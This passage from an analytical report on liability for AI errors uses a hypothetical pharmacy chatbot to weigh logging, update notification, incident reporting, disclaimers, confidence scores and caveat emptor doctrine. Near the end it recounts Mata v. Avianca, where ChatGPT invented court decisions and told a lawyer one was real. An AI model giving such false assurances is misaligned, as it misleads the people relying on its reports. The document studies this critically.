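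In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among the same companies. The agency has promised improvements, as the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* indicates. It now has more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). These changes may help, but inspectors will still struggle as long as employers can decide that the law does not cover them.

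A similar law for pharmacies would work better if it named the services it covered and required chains to file their results in a public register that keeps old results.

### Records of a single answer

An annual audit can reveal a pattern, but it says little about one person's case. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording and verifying the claims AI agents make, argues that a rejected job applicant needs evidence of what the system claimed about them and which source it used. The mother's lawyers would need a similar record of the son's conversation, with:

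- the version of the model and of the chain's instructions
- the son's exact words
- the answer he saw
- any entries the chatbot retrieved from the interaction table
- anything an employee did, such as approving the answer

With these records, the lawyers could distinguish errors that look identical to a customer. If the table did not list the combination, the people who maintain it had made a mistake. If it did and the chatbot retrieved the entry, the model had failed to act on a warning. If a pharmacist had approved the answer, the review had failed as well. The records would not show why the model failed to act on the warning, but the lawyers might not need that explanation.

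The chain has to save the answer itself because language models usually generate text partly at random, so asking again may produce a different answer. It also has to keep the record long enough for an injured person to find a lawyer. That may take more than six months, the minimum time for which Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. But keeping everything for years would put customers' privacy at risk, since the logs would contain the medical details of thousands of people. The chain could limit access to the logs and delete ordinary conversations sooner than those that led to a complaint.

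### Updates that nobody notices

Version records matter because a system can change without its users knowing. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which even expert users cannot explain why a new version gives a different output for the same input. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses AI to help decide whether stroke patients should be treated on site, transferred to a specialist centre or monitored. Doctors have little time, so they rely on what they have learned about the system over eight months of use.

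Then new software on the hospital's scanners alters the images, and the provider retrains the model to compensate. The model's overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often than before. The AI Act requires a new assessment if a change alters the system's intended purpose, or if the change was unplanned and affects compliance with the Act. This update meets neither condition, so the system remains within its approved limits.

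Four days later, a junior doctor who has not heard about the update monitors a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew the system's behaviour had changed.

Ferrario and Hatherley do not want providers to announce every update, because busy staff would stop reading the announcements. They propose a threshold. The provider measures several aspects of the system at launch, *m*(*t*₀), and again after each update, *m*(*tᵢ*). It must tell users about the update if the distance between the two sets of measurements is large enough:

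Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*tᵢ*)) > ε

The distance Δ can be the sum of the changes, and ε is a limit chosen for each use. In the stroke example, doctors would see a short notice on the screen where they make the decision, and auditors would get a detailed log.

Suppose an update at the pharmacy leaves the total at 40 dangerous answers a year. Dangerous answers to the 150,000 questions customers ask about themselves fall from 15 to 6, while those to the 50,000 questions about relatives rise from 25 to 34. Per 100,000 questions, the first rate falls from 10 to 4 and the second rises from 50 to 68, so the distance is 6 + 18 = 24. If the limit were 20, the developer would have to tell the chain. But if the developer measured only the overall rate, the distance would be zero and nobody would hear about the change.

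The proposal therefore depends on what the provider measures and where it sets the limit, which Ferrario and Hatherley leave to be justified case by case. Rare errors are also hard to track, since a rise from 25 to 34 could easily be chance. The chain could learn more by asking both versions the same few thousand questions and having a pharmacist read the answers where the advice changed.

### Reporting incidents

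Companies in the chain may also have to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within ten if someone has died. This duty will have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply. But if the chatbot counted as a medical device, its manufacturer would already have to report the mother's injury under the EU's separate rules for such devices.

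Article 55 of the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Serious harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident. But the developer can report the mother's injury only if it hears about it, so its contract with the chain should require the chain to pass on complaints of injury.

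California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers injuries that result from events such as a developer losing control of a model or someone stealing its weights, so a wrong answer about painkillers would not qualify. The reports are confidential, but the state is to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

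### Secrecy and security

Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and a competitor could use details of its training without paying for the research. Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data.

The objections to giving auditors access are mostly reasons to control it rather than refuse it. Casper and colleagues describe how auditors could use every white-box technique they list by running their analyses on the developer's computers, without being able to copy the weights. Auditors can also work in secure rooms and sign confidentiality agreements, as they do in other industries.

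Confidential audits require the public to trust the auditor's judgement. In New York, employers chose and paid their own auditors, which gave the auditors a reason not to upset them. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors at least disclose what access they had and which methods they used. A finding of "no dangerous answers" is much weaker evidence if the auditor spent only an afternoon testing the system through its website.

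Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are more suspicious of secrecy because the people who decide what to withhold often benefit from withholding it. Companies commonly argue that people would "game" a system if they knew how it worked. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone, a law professor, replies that this is a problem only if people can easily change what the system measures without genuinely improving their standing. Someone who pays bills on time for years to get a better credit score is not gaming the system, because they have become a better borrower.

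Cofone and Strandburg propose disclosure in stages. A company would first release its error rates and the distribution of outcomes across groups, which reveal almost nothing a competitor could copy. If the figures looked bad, the law would presume that the company must disclose more unless it could justify its secrecy. The pharmacy chain could publish its rate of dangerous answers, show its test reports to a regulator and give the son's conversation to the mother's lawyers, and none of these recipients would need the model's weights.

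A company can keep a lot secret even when no technical obstacle prevents disclosure, as the dispute over nH Predict shows. UnitedHealth's subsidiary used this system to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Cofone, citing an investigation by the news outlet STAT, writes that managers wanted patients' stays to be within 1 per cent of the predictions. A Senate inquiry found that the company's refusals of such care more than doubled after the system was introduced. According to the lawsuit over the system, about nine in ten appeals succeeded, but fewer than one in 500 patients appealed.

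On those figures, fewer than 200 of every 100,000 refusals would have reached an appeal, and about 180 of those would have been reversed. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so we can't conclude that nine in ten of the other refusals were also wrong. But the figures gave the company good reason to check, and anyone could have understood them without knowing how the algorithm worked.

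In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents about its internal AI review board. It did not order the company to publish its source code. The order gives the patients' lawyers evidence about how people used the predictions, which the code alone could not supply. It is not a finding that the company did anything wrong. The order came after years of litigation, when some of the patients had already lost their care.

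## Whether caveats change what users do

A caveat tells users that an output may be wrong or has limits. It can reach them before they act, whereas an audit or a court order usually comes after someone has been hurt. It is also the cheapest safeguard a company can add, because nobody needs access to the model. ChatGPT's standard notice is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

A general caveat applies to the whole system. A specific caveat describes a weakness in one answer, such as "no source found for this dose". Measured confidence is a numerical estimate of the chance that an answer is right, such as "85% confident".

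A caveat would protect the mother in the pharmacy case only if her son noticed and understood it, and he may have seen the same words under a hundred harmless answers. It would also have to be specific to this answer, because a general caveat gives him no more reason to doubt this answer than the previous one. He would also need a way to act on the warning, such as calling a pharmacist at a number shown beside it.

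Even a caveat that makes him doubtful may not change what he does. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research relevant to chatbots that organisations offer under their own names, as the pharmacy chain does. They separate scepticism, checking and reliance, because a user can doubt an answer and follow it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Of the 18 studies they compare, only two examined scepticism and six checking. Most of the evidence is about whether people relied on the AI.

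### What a notice on every answer can tell the user

If the pharmacy chain puts the same notice under all 200,000 answers, the notice is certain to appear whether or not the answer is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is dangerous, given the notice, is

P(dangerous | notice) = P(notice | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(notice) = 1 × 1/5,000 ÷ 1 = 1/5,000

The chance is the same without the notice. A customer who has never used a chatbot may learn from the notice that chatbots make mistakes, but it does not identify which answers are wrong.

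Now suppose the chain has software that flags 75 per cent of dangerous answers and 2 per cent of sound ones:

| | Dangerous | Sound | Total | Chance that an answer is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 3,999 | 4,029 | 1 in 134 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 195,961 | 195,971 | 1 in 19,600 |
| All answers | 40 | 199,960 | 200,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

A flagged answer is about 37 times more likely to be dangerous than the average answer. The chain could send flagged answers to a pharmacist, at the cost calculated earlier, or show customers the flag and rely on them to check the answers.

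If the general notice leads one customer in 20 to phone a pharmacist, pharmacists would take 10,000 calls a year, two of them about dangerous answers. If the flag leads one in five of the customers who see it to phone, pharmacists would take only about 800 calls, but six would be about dangerous answers.

Flagging answers also has drawbacks. Because 133 of every 134 flagged answers are sound, a customer who phones a few times and always hears that the combination is fine may stop phoning. Customers may also assume that an unflagged answer is safe, although ten dangerous answers a year would not be flagged.

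The chain could make a notice more informative even without such software. In the earlier example, answers about relatives were five times as likely to be dangerous as answers to customers asking about themselves. A warning shown only on questions about relatives would therefore indicate a higher risk, and the son would have seen it.

### Experiments with general caveats

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3 per cent of the time without the warning and 15.9 per cent with it.

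The title overstates the result. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Students in both groups also took little notice of the advice, so there was little reliance on it for the warning to reduce. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial could not show whether a warning helps people reject bad advice specifically.

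That ability is half of appropriate reliance, which means following an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) measured both halves with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

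One group saw the plain advice. A second group saw it with a fixed disclaimer, which reminded them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third saw the model's less certain words highlighted, and a fourth saw advice that implied the answer without stating it. Bo and colleagues then looked at the cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer and calculated

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

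A ratio of 1 means that people were no likelier to follow good advice than bad. These are the results for the law-test questions:

| Advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). Highlighting and implied answers made people reject more bad advice, but also seemed to make them follow less of the good advice.

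The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the estimation task. Bo and colleagues tried three definitions of following advice for this task: moving towards it at all, moving more than halfway, and adopting it almost completely. Under the strictest definition, people with the disclaimer rejected 79 per cent of bad advice, compared with 68 per cent for people without it. They also followed less of the good advice, 39 per cent compared with 47 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance.

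The law-test result is encouraging but uncertain. The researchers compared the ratio 12 times across the two tasks, so one result at p = 0.04 could easily occur by chance. The disclaimer also did not significantly raise the number of law-test questions people got right. Unlike the son, everyone in the study had worked out an answer before seeing the advice, so they had something to compare it with.

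*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides better support for general caveats. In the study, 419 people saw 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were correct, six contained subtle inventions and six contained glaring ones. In one example, the correct answer gave a colour as white, the subtle version changed it to pale violet, and the glaring version called it neon green and a closely guarded secret of space agencies. For about half the participants, every answer carried a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

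The warning lowered people's ratings of the false answers without significantly lowering their ratings of the true ones. This is consistent with the calculation above, because the warning did not tell readers which answers were false. It may have prompted them to use what they already knew, and most people have some idea whether neon green is plausible. The effect was small, and the warning barely changed how often people chose to share an answer. The effect would probably be even smaller for the son, who knew too little about blood thinners to find the wrong answer odd.

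*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that a disclaimer can even increase trust. One participant said that it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. This is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. Its 52 participants gave 378 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 among people who saw a bold disclaimer and 3.12 among people who saw none, so the ratings mainly measured something other than the disclaimer's influence.

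### More detailed warnings

A fuller explanation might do more than a short notice at the bottom of the screen. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* with 500 American adults, who all read the same five health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the usual general notice. The others first went through cards that each described a risk of language models, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. The cards stayed on screen for at least five seconds, and participants had to rate how important each one was.

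The cards reduced average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks reduced it more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how language models work made no clear difference.

But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew more about AI gained confidence from the cards. Those who knew less lost more trust and gained no confidence, which suggests that they became warier without learning when to rely on a chatbot.

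Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people could tell good answers from bad, so people with lower trust may have rejected more of both. That would be a mixed result for the pharmacy, because 4,999 of every 5,000 answers are not dangerous, and a customer who ignores a correct warning about two medicines can also end up in hospital. A pharmacy chain also probably wouldn't make its customers study a set of cards before they ask about ibuprofen.

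Warnings about where a system tends to fail look more useful than general warnings, for which Blanchard and colleagues found the weakest and most mixed results. In a 2023 study they cite, people who received short descriptions of an AI system's typical errors became better at catching them in three kinds of task. None of the studies they reviewed compared risky subjects with safe ones in the same experiment, so none showed that a warning about riskier subjects would make people check an answer about blood thinners more carefully than one about cough drops.

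### Confidence scores

People disagree about what a confidence score measures, even though a number seems more precise than a warning. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence scores. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

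In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by the same researchers, 79 per cent said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of the least common ways respondents checked its answers.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label or percentage, some with sources and some with neither. These additions slightly changed how people judged the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever version they saw.

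A percentage would be a poor way to warn the pharmacy's customers even if they all read it correctly. An average answer has a 99.98 per cent chance of not being dangerous, and a flagged one has a 99.3 per cent chance. A customer who saw "99% safe" under a flagged answer would probably feel reassured, even though that answer was 37 times as likely as average to be dangerous. The warning "This answer needs checking" gives less information but would be more likely to make a customer call.

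More detailed displays of uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at detecting its errors. A more structured display led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

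### Something the user can do

"Check important info" is reasonable advice only if the user has a practical way to check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In about three-quarters of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Only 1.33 per cent of those answers included a web address, while about 21 per cent by their estimate, roughly 16 times as many, referred to research, experts or some other authority.

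Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of these exchanges. They were about a quarter more likely to do either, relative to carrying on, when the chatbot had suggested checking. This does not prove that the suggestion caused the difference, because chatbots may suggest checking mostly when an answer is doubtful. The transcripts also don't show whether users looked something up elsewhere, or what happened to those who read an answer and left.

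Links to sources seem to help because they make checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. If the son's answer had linked to the leaflet for his mother's blood thinner, he could have looked for the painkiller's name in it. A pharmacist's phone number would have been better, because he could have asked someone who knew about her other illnesses.

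### The decline of medical disclaimers

AI models have largely stopped including caveats in their answers to medical questions, possibly because developers removed them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3 per cent for 2022 models to 12.4 per cent for 2023, 7.5 per cent for 2024 and 0.97 per cent for 2025.

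The fall in disclaimers is probably real, but the starting point is uncertain because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included disclaimers in 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 per cent of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions. None of the 2025 models included one on that subject. A pharmacy customer asking such a question has therefore almost never seen a disclaimer in the answer, although the website may show a notice below the chat.

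In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) had four models from 2024 and 2025 answer 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. Of the 908 answers, 97 per cent advised seeing a medical professional, at least if the symptoms continued. This appears to conflict with the finding of Sharma and colleagues, but they deliberately excluded advice to consult a doctor because it does not tell the reader anything about the model's limits. Reis also used only questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, for whom seeing a doctor is often the obvious advice.

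Advice that appears in 97 per cent of answers has nearly the same weakness as a notice on all of them. Advice to seek help urgently was more informative. Patients whose cases the human raters considered low in urgency sent 34 per cent of the questions but received only 15 of the 213 answers that gave this advice, or 7 per cent. The models evidently adjusted their advice to the patient's symptoms. But Reis did not check whether the answers were correct, so the study does not show that models give stronger warnings when they are wrong. The son's question described no symptoms, and his mother's emergency began only after he had followed the answer.

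Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Every answer from a pharmacy chatbot is a medical answer, so a fixed disclaimer would be one more notice that never changes. Matching the wording to the danger, as they suggest, is much better. Dropping the standard disclaimer from chatbots' answers probably did little harm in itself, since such disclaimers seem to achieve little. It would matter more if developers had also stopped models from warning about particular risks, but neither study measured this.

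### The case against mandatory disclosure

Lawmakers could require caveats, as they already require disclosures about loans, medical treatments and investments. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that such rules rarely achieve their aims. People often do not read disclosures, do not understand them, or do not use them when they decide. Each new disclosure also competes with the others for attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider thought that lawmakers like disclosure rules because the rules seem cheap and offend few people, and that such rules can take the place of more effective ones.

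A short notice avoids part of this criticism because anyone can read it in a few seconds. But the son would see it along with a cookie banner, a privacy notice and the terms of use, and he has learned to click past all of them.

Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was too high exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret. Participants who were told about the incentive allowed for some of the bias but not enough, and did worse than those who were not told.

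The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a language model has no reason to give worse advice when a notice appears under it, but the people who run the chatbot might behave more like the advisers. A manager who has approved a notice may feel that customers now accept the risk, and be less willing to pay for a pharmacist. The same company may also advertise its chatbot as reliable. Blanchard and colleagues point out that such advertising can suppress the doubts the notice was supposed to raise.

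### What a cheap notice is worth

The best argument for caveats is that they cost almost nothing, so even a small effect makes them worthwhile. Reis cites an earlier experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer from a conversational assistant were more likely to contact a health professional. On Bo and colleagues' law-test questions, a disclaimer cut the share of bad advice that people followed from 56 to 44 per cent, a fall of about a fifth. If a notice reduced the pharmacy's injuries by the same proportion, they would fall from four a year to just over three, saving about 43,000 euros. Under the Hand formula, the chain would have to display the notice even if the true effect were a tenth as large.

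Overestimating the effect of a notice could lead the chain to drop the pharmacist's review, which saves 150,000 euros a year and costs 120,000. If a notice had already prevented a fifth of the injuries, the review would save only 120,000 and just break even. With the slightly larger effect from the law test, it would save about 118,000, and the chain could argue that it no longer had a duty to pay for the review. With only the notice, about three people a year would be injured, compared with one under the review alone. A chain that wanted to drop the review would therefore have a financial reason to believe that its notice worked, but one result on two law-test questions is not enough to support that belief.

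The chain could run its own test by trying different warnings on flagged answers and counting how many customers phone the pharmacist. That would still measure only what users do. The mother would not see any of the warnings and would depend on her son to read one and act on it.

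## When it is fair to leave the risk with the buyer

The pharmacy chain might answer that it did warn the son, and that a customer who follows an answer after a warning takes the risk himself. This defence relies on an old rule of trade called buyer beware (in Latin, *caveat emptor*), under which the buyer bears the risk of faults that the seller did not promise against. The rule sounds harsh in the mother's case, but people accept it at flea markets without complaint, and there is a reasonable argument for it:

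1. The buyer can inspect the goods, or ask the seller to promise that they are sound.
2. A buyer who is not satisfied can refuse the goods or offer less for them.
3. After the sale, the buyer decides how to use the goods.
4. The buyer should therefore bear the loss if the goods turn out to be faulty, unless the seller promised otherwise.

Suppose a student pays 100 euros for an old bicycle when a shop would charge 250 for a similar one with a guarantee. The student has saved 150 euros by taking the risk, so it would be odd if they could also make the seller pay for repairs.

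### How the rule lost ground

In the English case *Chandelor v Lopus* (1603), a goldsmith sold a man a stone for 100 pounds, saying it was a bezoar, a mass from an animal's stomach that people believed could counteract poison. It was not a bezoar, but the buyer lost his case because the goldsmith had only said it was one and had not warranted it, or formally promised that it was. According to the surviving report, it did not matter whether the goldsmith knew it was not a bezoar. Like the son, the buyer relied on a confident statement about a medicine he could not test.

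Courts gradually came to hold sellers to promises they had not made. In *Gardiner v Gray* (1815), a merchant bought bags of waste silk that turned out to be too poor to sell under that name. Lord Ellenborough held that buyer beware does not apply when the buyer has had no opportunity to inspect, and remarked that nobody buys goods "to lay them on a dunghill". Britain wrote these promises, called implied warranties, into a statute in 1893, and American states later adopted similar ones in the Uniform Commercial Code. Under the code, a merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows that the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's skill, the goods must suit that purpose too.

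The code keeps part of the old rule. A buyer who has examined the goods, or refused to, has no implied warranty against defects that the examination should have revealed. Under the official commentary, what an examination should reveal depends on the buyer's expertise. A professional takes the risk of faults that a professional in the field ought to notice, while anyone else takes the risk only of faults a layperson would notice. Neither takes the risk of a latent defect, which a reasonable inspection by the buyer would not reveal.

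A free answer on a website is probably not a sale of goods, so these rules may not apply directly to the pharmacy, but they still suggest a sensible way to think about the case. The son could read all of the chatbot's answer, but he had no way to see that it was wrong. The fault was latent to him, though a pharmacist would have noticed it at once.

*Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960) shows why the buyer's right to refuse may offer little protection. Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed while she was driving and the car hit a wall. The small print limited the maker's responsibility to replacing faulty parts, and all the large American carmakers used the same form. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce the limit because a buyer could neither inspect the steering properly nor find better terms elsewhere. It also allowed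 Helen Henningsen to claim, although she had not bought the car or signed the contract.

### What a customer can find out

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. A buyer can see a shirt's colour in the shop but has to eat tinned tuna to know how it tastes. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. A patient who has had an appendix removed, for example, usually cannot tell whether the operation was necessary.

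A customer can see a chatbot's price before using it and can soon tell whether it is quick and polite, but the accuracy of its advice about medicines is mostly a credence quality, which customers can't judge even after using it. Only one in ten of the pharmacy's dangerous answers causes an injury. In the other nine cases, whoever takes the tablets feels fine, and the customer concludes that the advice was good.

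Experience with the chatbot does not help much either. A customer who asks ten questions a year would get a dangerous answer about once in 500 years, and one that caused an injury about once in 5,000 years. Even a customer who tried 20 questions first and knew that all the answers were right could rule out only a failure rate above about one in seven.

Under the first premise, the buyer can also ask the seller for a promise. The son could have asked the chatbot whether it was sure, but he would have been asking the product, not the company. The chain's staff could have given him a real promise, but an employee who knew enough to promise that the chatbot's answer was right could have answered the question directly.

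### When quality is hidden

If customers cannot recognise a safer chatbot, they will not pay extra for one. George Akerlof explained the consequences in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. Average quality then falls, buyers offer even less, and more good cars leave the market.

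The same thing could happen to pharmacies. Suppose several chains charge for each answer from a chatbot, and an answer is worth 2 euros to a customer before allowing for the risk of injury. The expected loss from injuries is 1 euro per question without a pharmacist's review and 25 cents with one. The chatbot costs a chain 80 cents per question to run, and the review adds 60 cents.

| | Without review | With review |
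|---|---|---|
| Value to the customer after expected injuries | €1.00 | €1.75 |
| Cost to the chain | €0.80 | €1.40 |
| Combined gain | €0.20 | €0.35 |

The reviewed answers are the better bargain. But if half the chains review their answers and customers cannot tell which, customers will pay at most the average value, 1.375 euros. The careful chains then lose 2.5 cents on every answer and stop the reviews, which leaves only the less safe, unreviewed answers on the market. Customers eventually notice that the average value has fallen and pay no more than 1 euro.

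Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can prevent this. Suppose every chain had to compensate everyone its answers injured. Customers could then pay up to 2 euros for an answer from any chain. A careful chain would spend 1.65 euros per answer, including 25 cents in compensation, while a careless one would spend 1.80. The careful chain could charge less, so customers would get the safer product without having to recognise it. A buyer-beware rule removes this incentive to be careful in markets where buyers cannot judge quality for themselves.

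These figures assume that compensation fully makes up for an injury, which it rarely does. Reputation could also do some of what a guarantee does, because a pharmacy chain has more to lose from a scandal than a stranger selling a car. But the chain's reputation suffers only if people connect the injury with the chatbot, and a family may well blame the bleeding on the mother's age.

### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

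In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to make the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, bear the loss. That party then has a reason to take precautions, and nobody else needs to know which precaution is best.

The chain is clearly the cheaper avoider, even though the third premise, that the buyer decides how to use the product, seems to leave the risk with the son. He could have phoned a pharmacist before giving his mother the tablets. But suppose a call costs a customer 5 euros in time and trouble. If every customer called after every answer, they would spend a million euros a year to avoid at most 200,000 euros of losses, without counting the pharmacists' time. The pharmacist's review costs the chain 120,000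 euros and prevents 150,000 euros of losses.

An unmarked answer carries an expected loss of 1 euro, and checking it costs 5 euros. Under the Hand formula, a son who does not check is therefore behaving reasonably, even if the website tells him to check everything.

He would be in a weaker position if he had ignored a specific warning. The flagged answers in the previous section had a one in 134 chance of being dangerous, which makes the expected loss about 37 euros. A customer who sees "This answer needs checking" beside a pharmacist's number should call if the trouble of calling is worth only 5 euros to him. The chain would still do better to send flagged answers straight to the pharmacist, because customers may not notice the flag.

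Customers are also the ones who can most easily avoid some errors. The chain cannot know that the mother has kidney disease, but her son may know or be able to ask her. If the chatbot asked about her kidneys and he typed "fine" without finding out, it would be fair for him to bear some responsibility. It would be less fair if the chatbot never asked, because the chain should have known that customers forget to mention such things.

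Even then, his mother would be the one in hospital. On the earlier figures, 25 of the 40 dangerous answers a year are about relatives, so about five of every eight people injured would not have asked the question. The case for buyer beware does not cover them, because they inspected nothing, received no discount and could not refuse an answer they never saw. The mother could claim against her son for choosing to trust the chatbot, as a defender of the rule might propose, but the claim would fail if he had behaved reasonably. She would then bear a loss that the chain could have prevented for less than it cost her.

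### Buyers who can look after themselves

The argument is much stronger between the chain and its developer. A large chain can test the model on thousands of questions before it signs a contract, hire lawyers to negotiate and choose another supplier. Suppose the developer charges 1.50 euros per question if it accepts responsibility for injuries, or 60 cents if the chain accepts it. A chain that takes the cheaper contract saves 90 cents per question, spends 60 cents on the pharmacist's review and expects to pay 25 cents in compensation. That leaves it 5 cents ahead, and it has no reason to complain when an injury occurs.

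Such a contract divides the loss fairly between two companies that understood what they were signing, but it cannot take away the mother's claim, since she was not a party to it. A single independent pharmacy would have trouble using the same freedom to agree to such a contract, because it could not afford to have thousands of test answers marked and so has to trust the developer nearly as much as its own customers do.

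Buyer beware is also reasonable when little can go wrong. If someone watches a dull film because a free chatbot recommended it, they lose an evening, and working out who was to blame would take more effort than the loss justifies. A volunteer who publishes a useful program and earns nothing from it also has a stronger case than a company for not being held responsible for the results. But a free tool can still be dangerous, and a company can offer one for profit. The pharmacy chain offers its chatbot for free because it hopes to save on staff and sell more medicines.

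A more serious worry is that liability will keep useful products off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the American vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough led two of its three domestic manufacturers to withdraw. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the public fund for vaccine injuries, paid for by a tax on each dose. This protected the manufacturers from most lawsuits without leaving injured children's families to bear the loss themselves.

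The worry has a sound economic basis, because a company pays for the injuries its product causes but earns nothing for most of those it prevents. If customers would guess without the chatbot, and their guesses would injure six people a year, then the chatbot, which injures four, makes people safer. If the chain had to pay 200,000 euros a year for those four injuries, it might close the service, and two more people would be injured every year. A legislator who feared this could cap damages or set up a fund. In the pharmacy's case, though, the review reduces the injuries to one a year, and the chain would probably pay for it rather than close a service that customers value at 2 euros an answer.

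### The lawyer's duty to check

Lawyers who use AI have much less reason to complain about bearing the risk. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had said yes. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, the passenger's lawyers at first stood by them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool for help was not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

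Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a few minutes, so an invented case is not a latent defect to a lawyer. Lawyers had a duty to read the cases they cite long before chatbots existed. They are paid for their judgement, and the court and the client rely on it. Like the mother, the client may suffer from an output he never saw.

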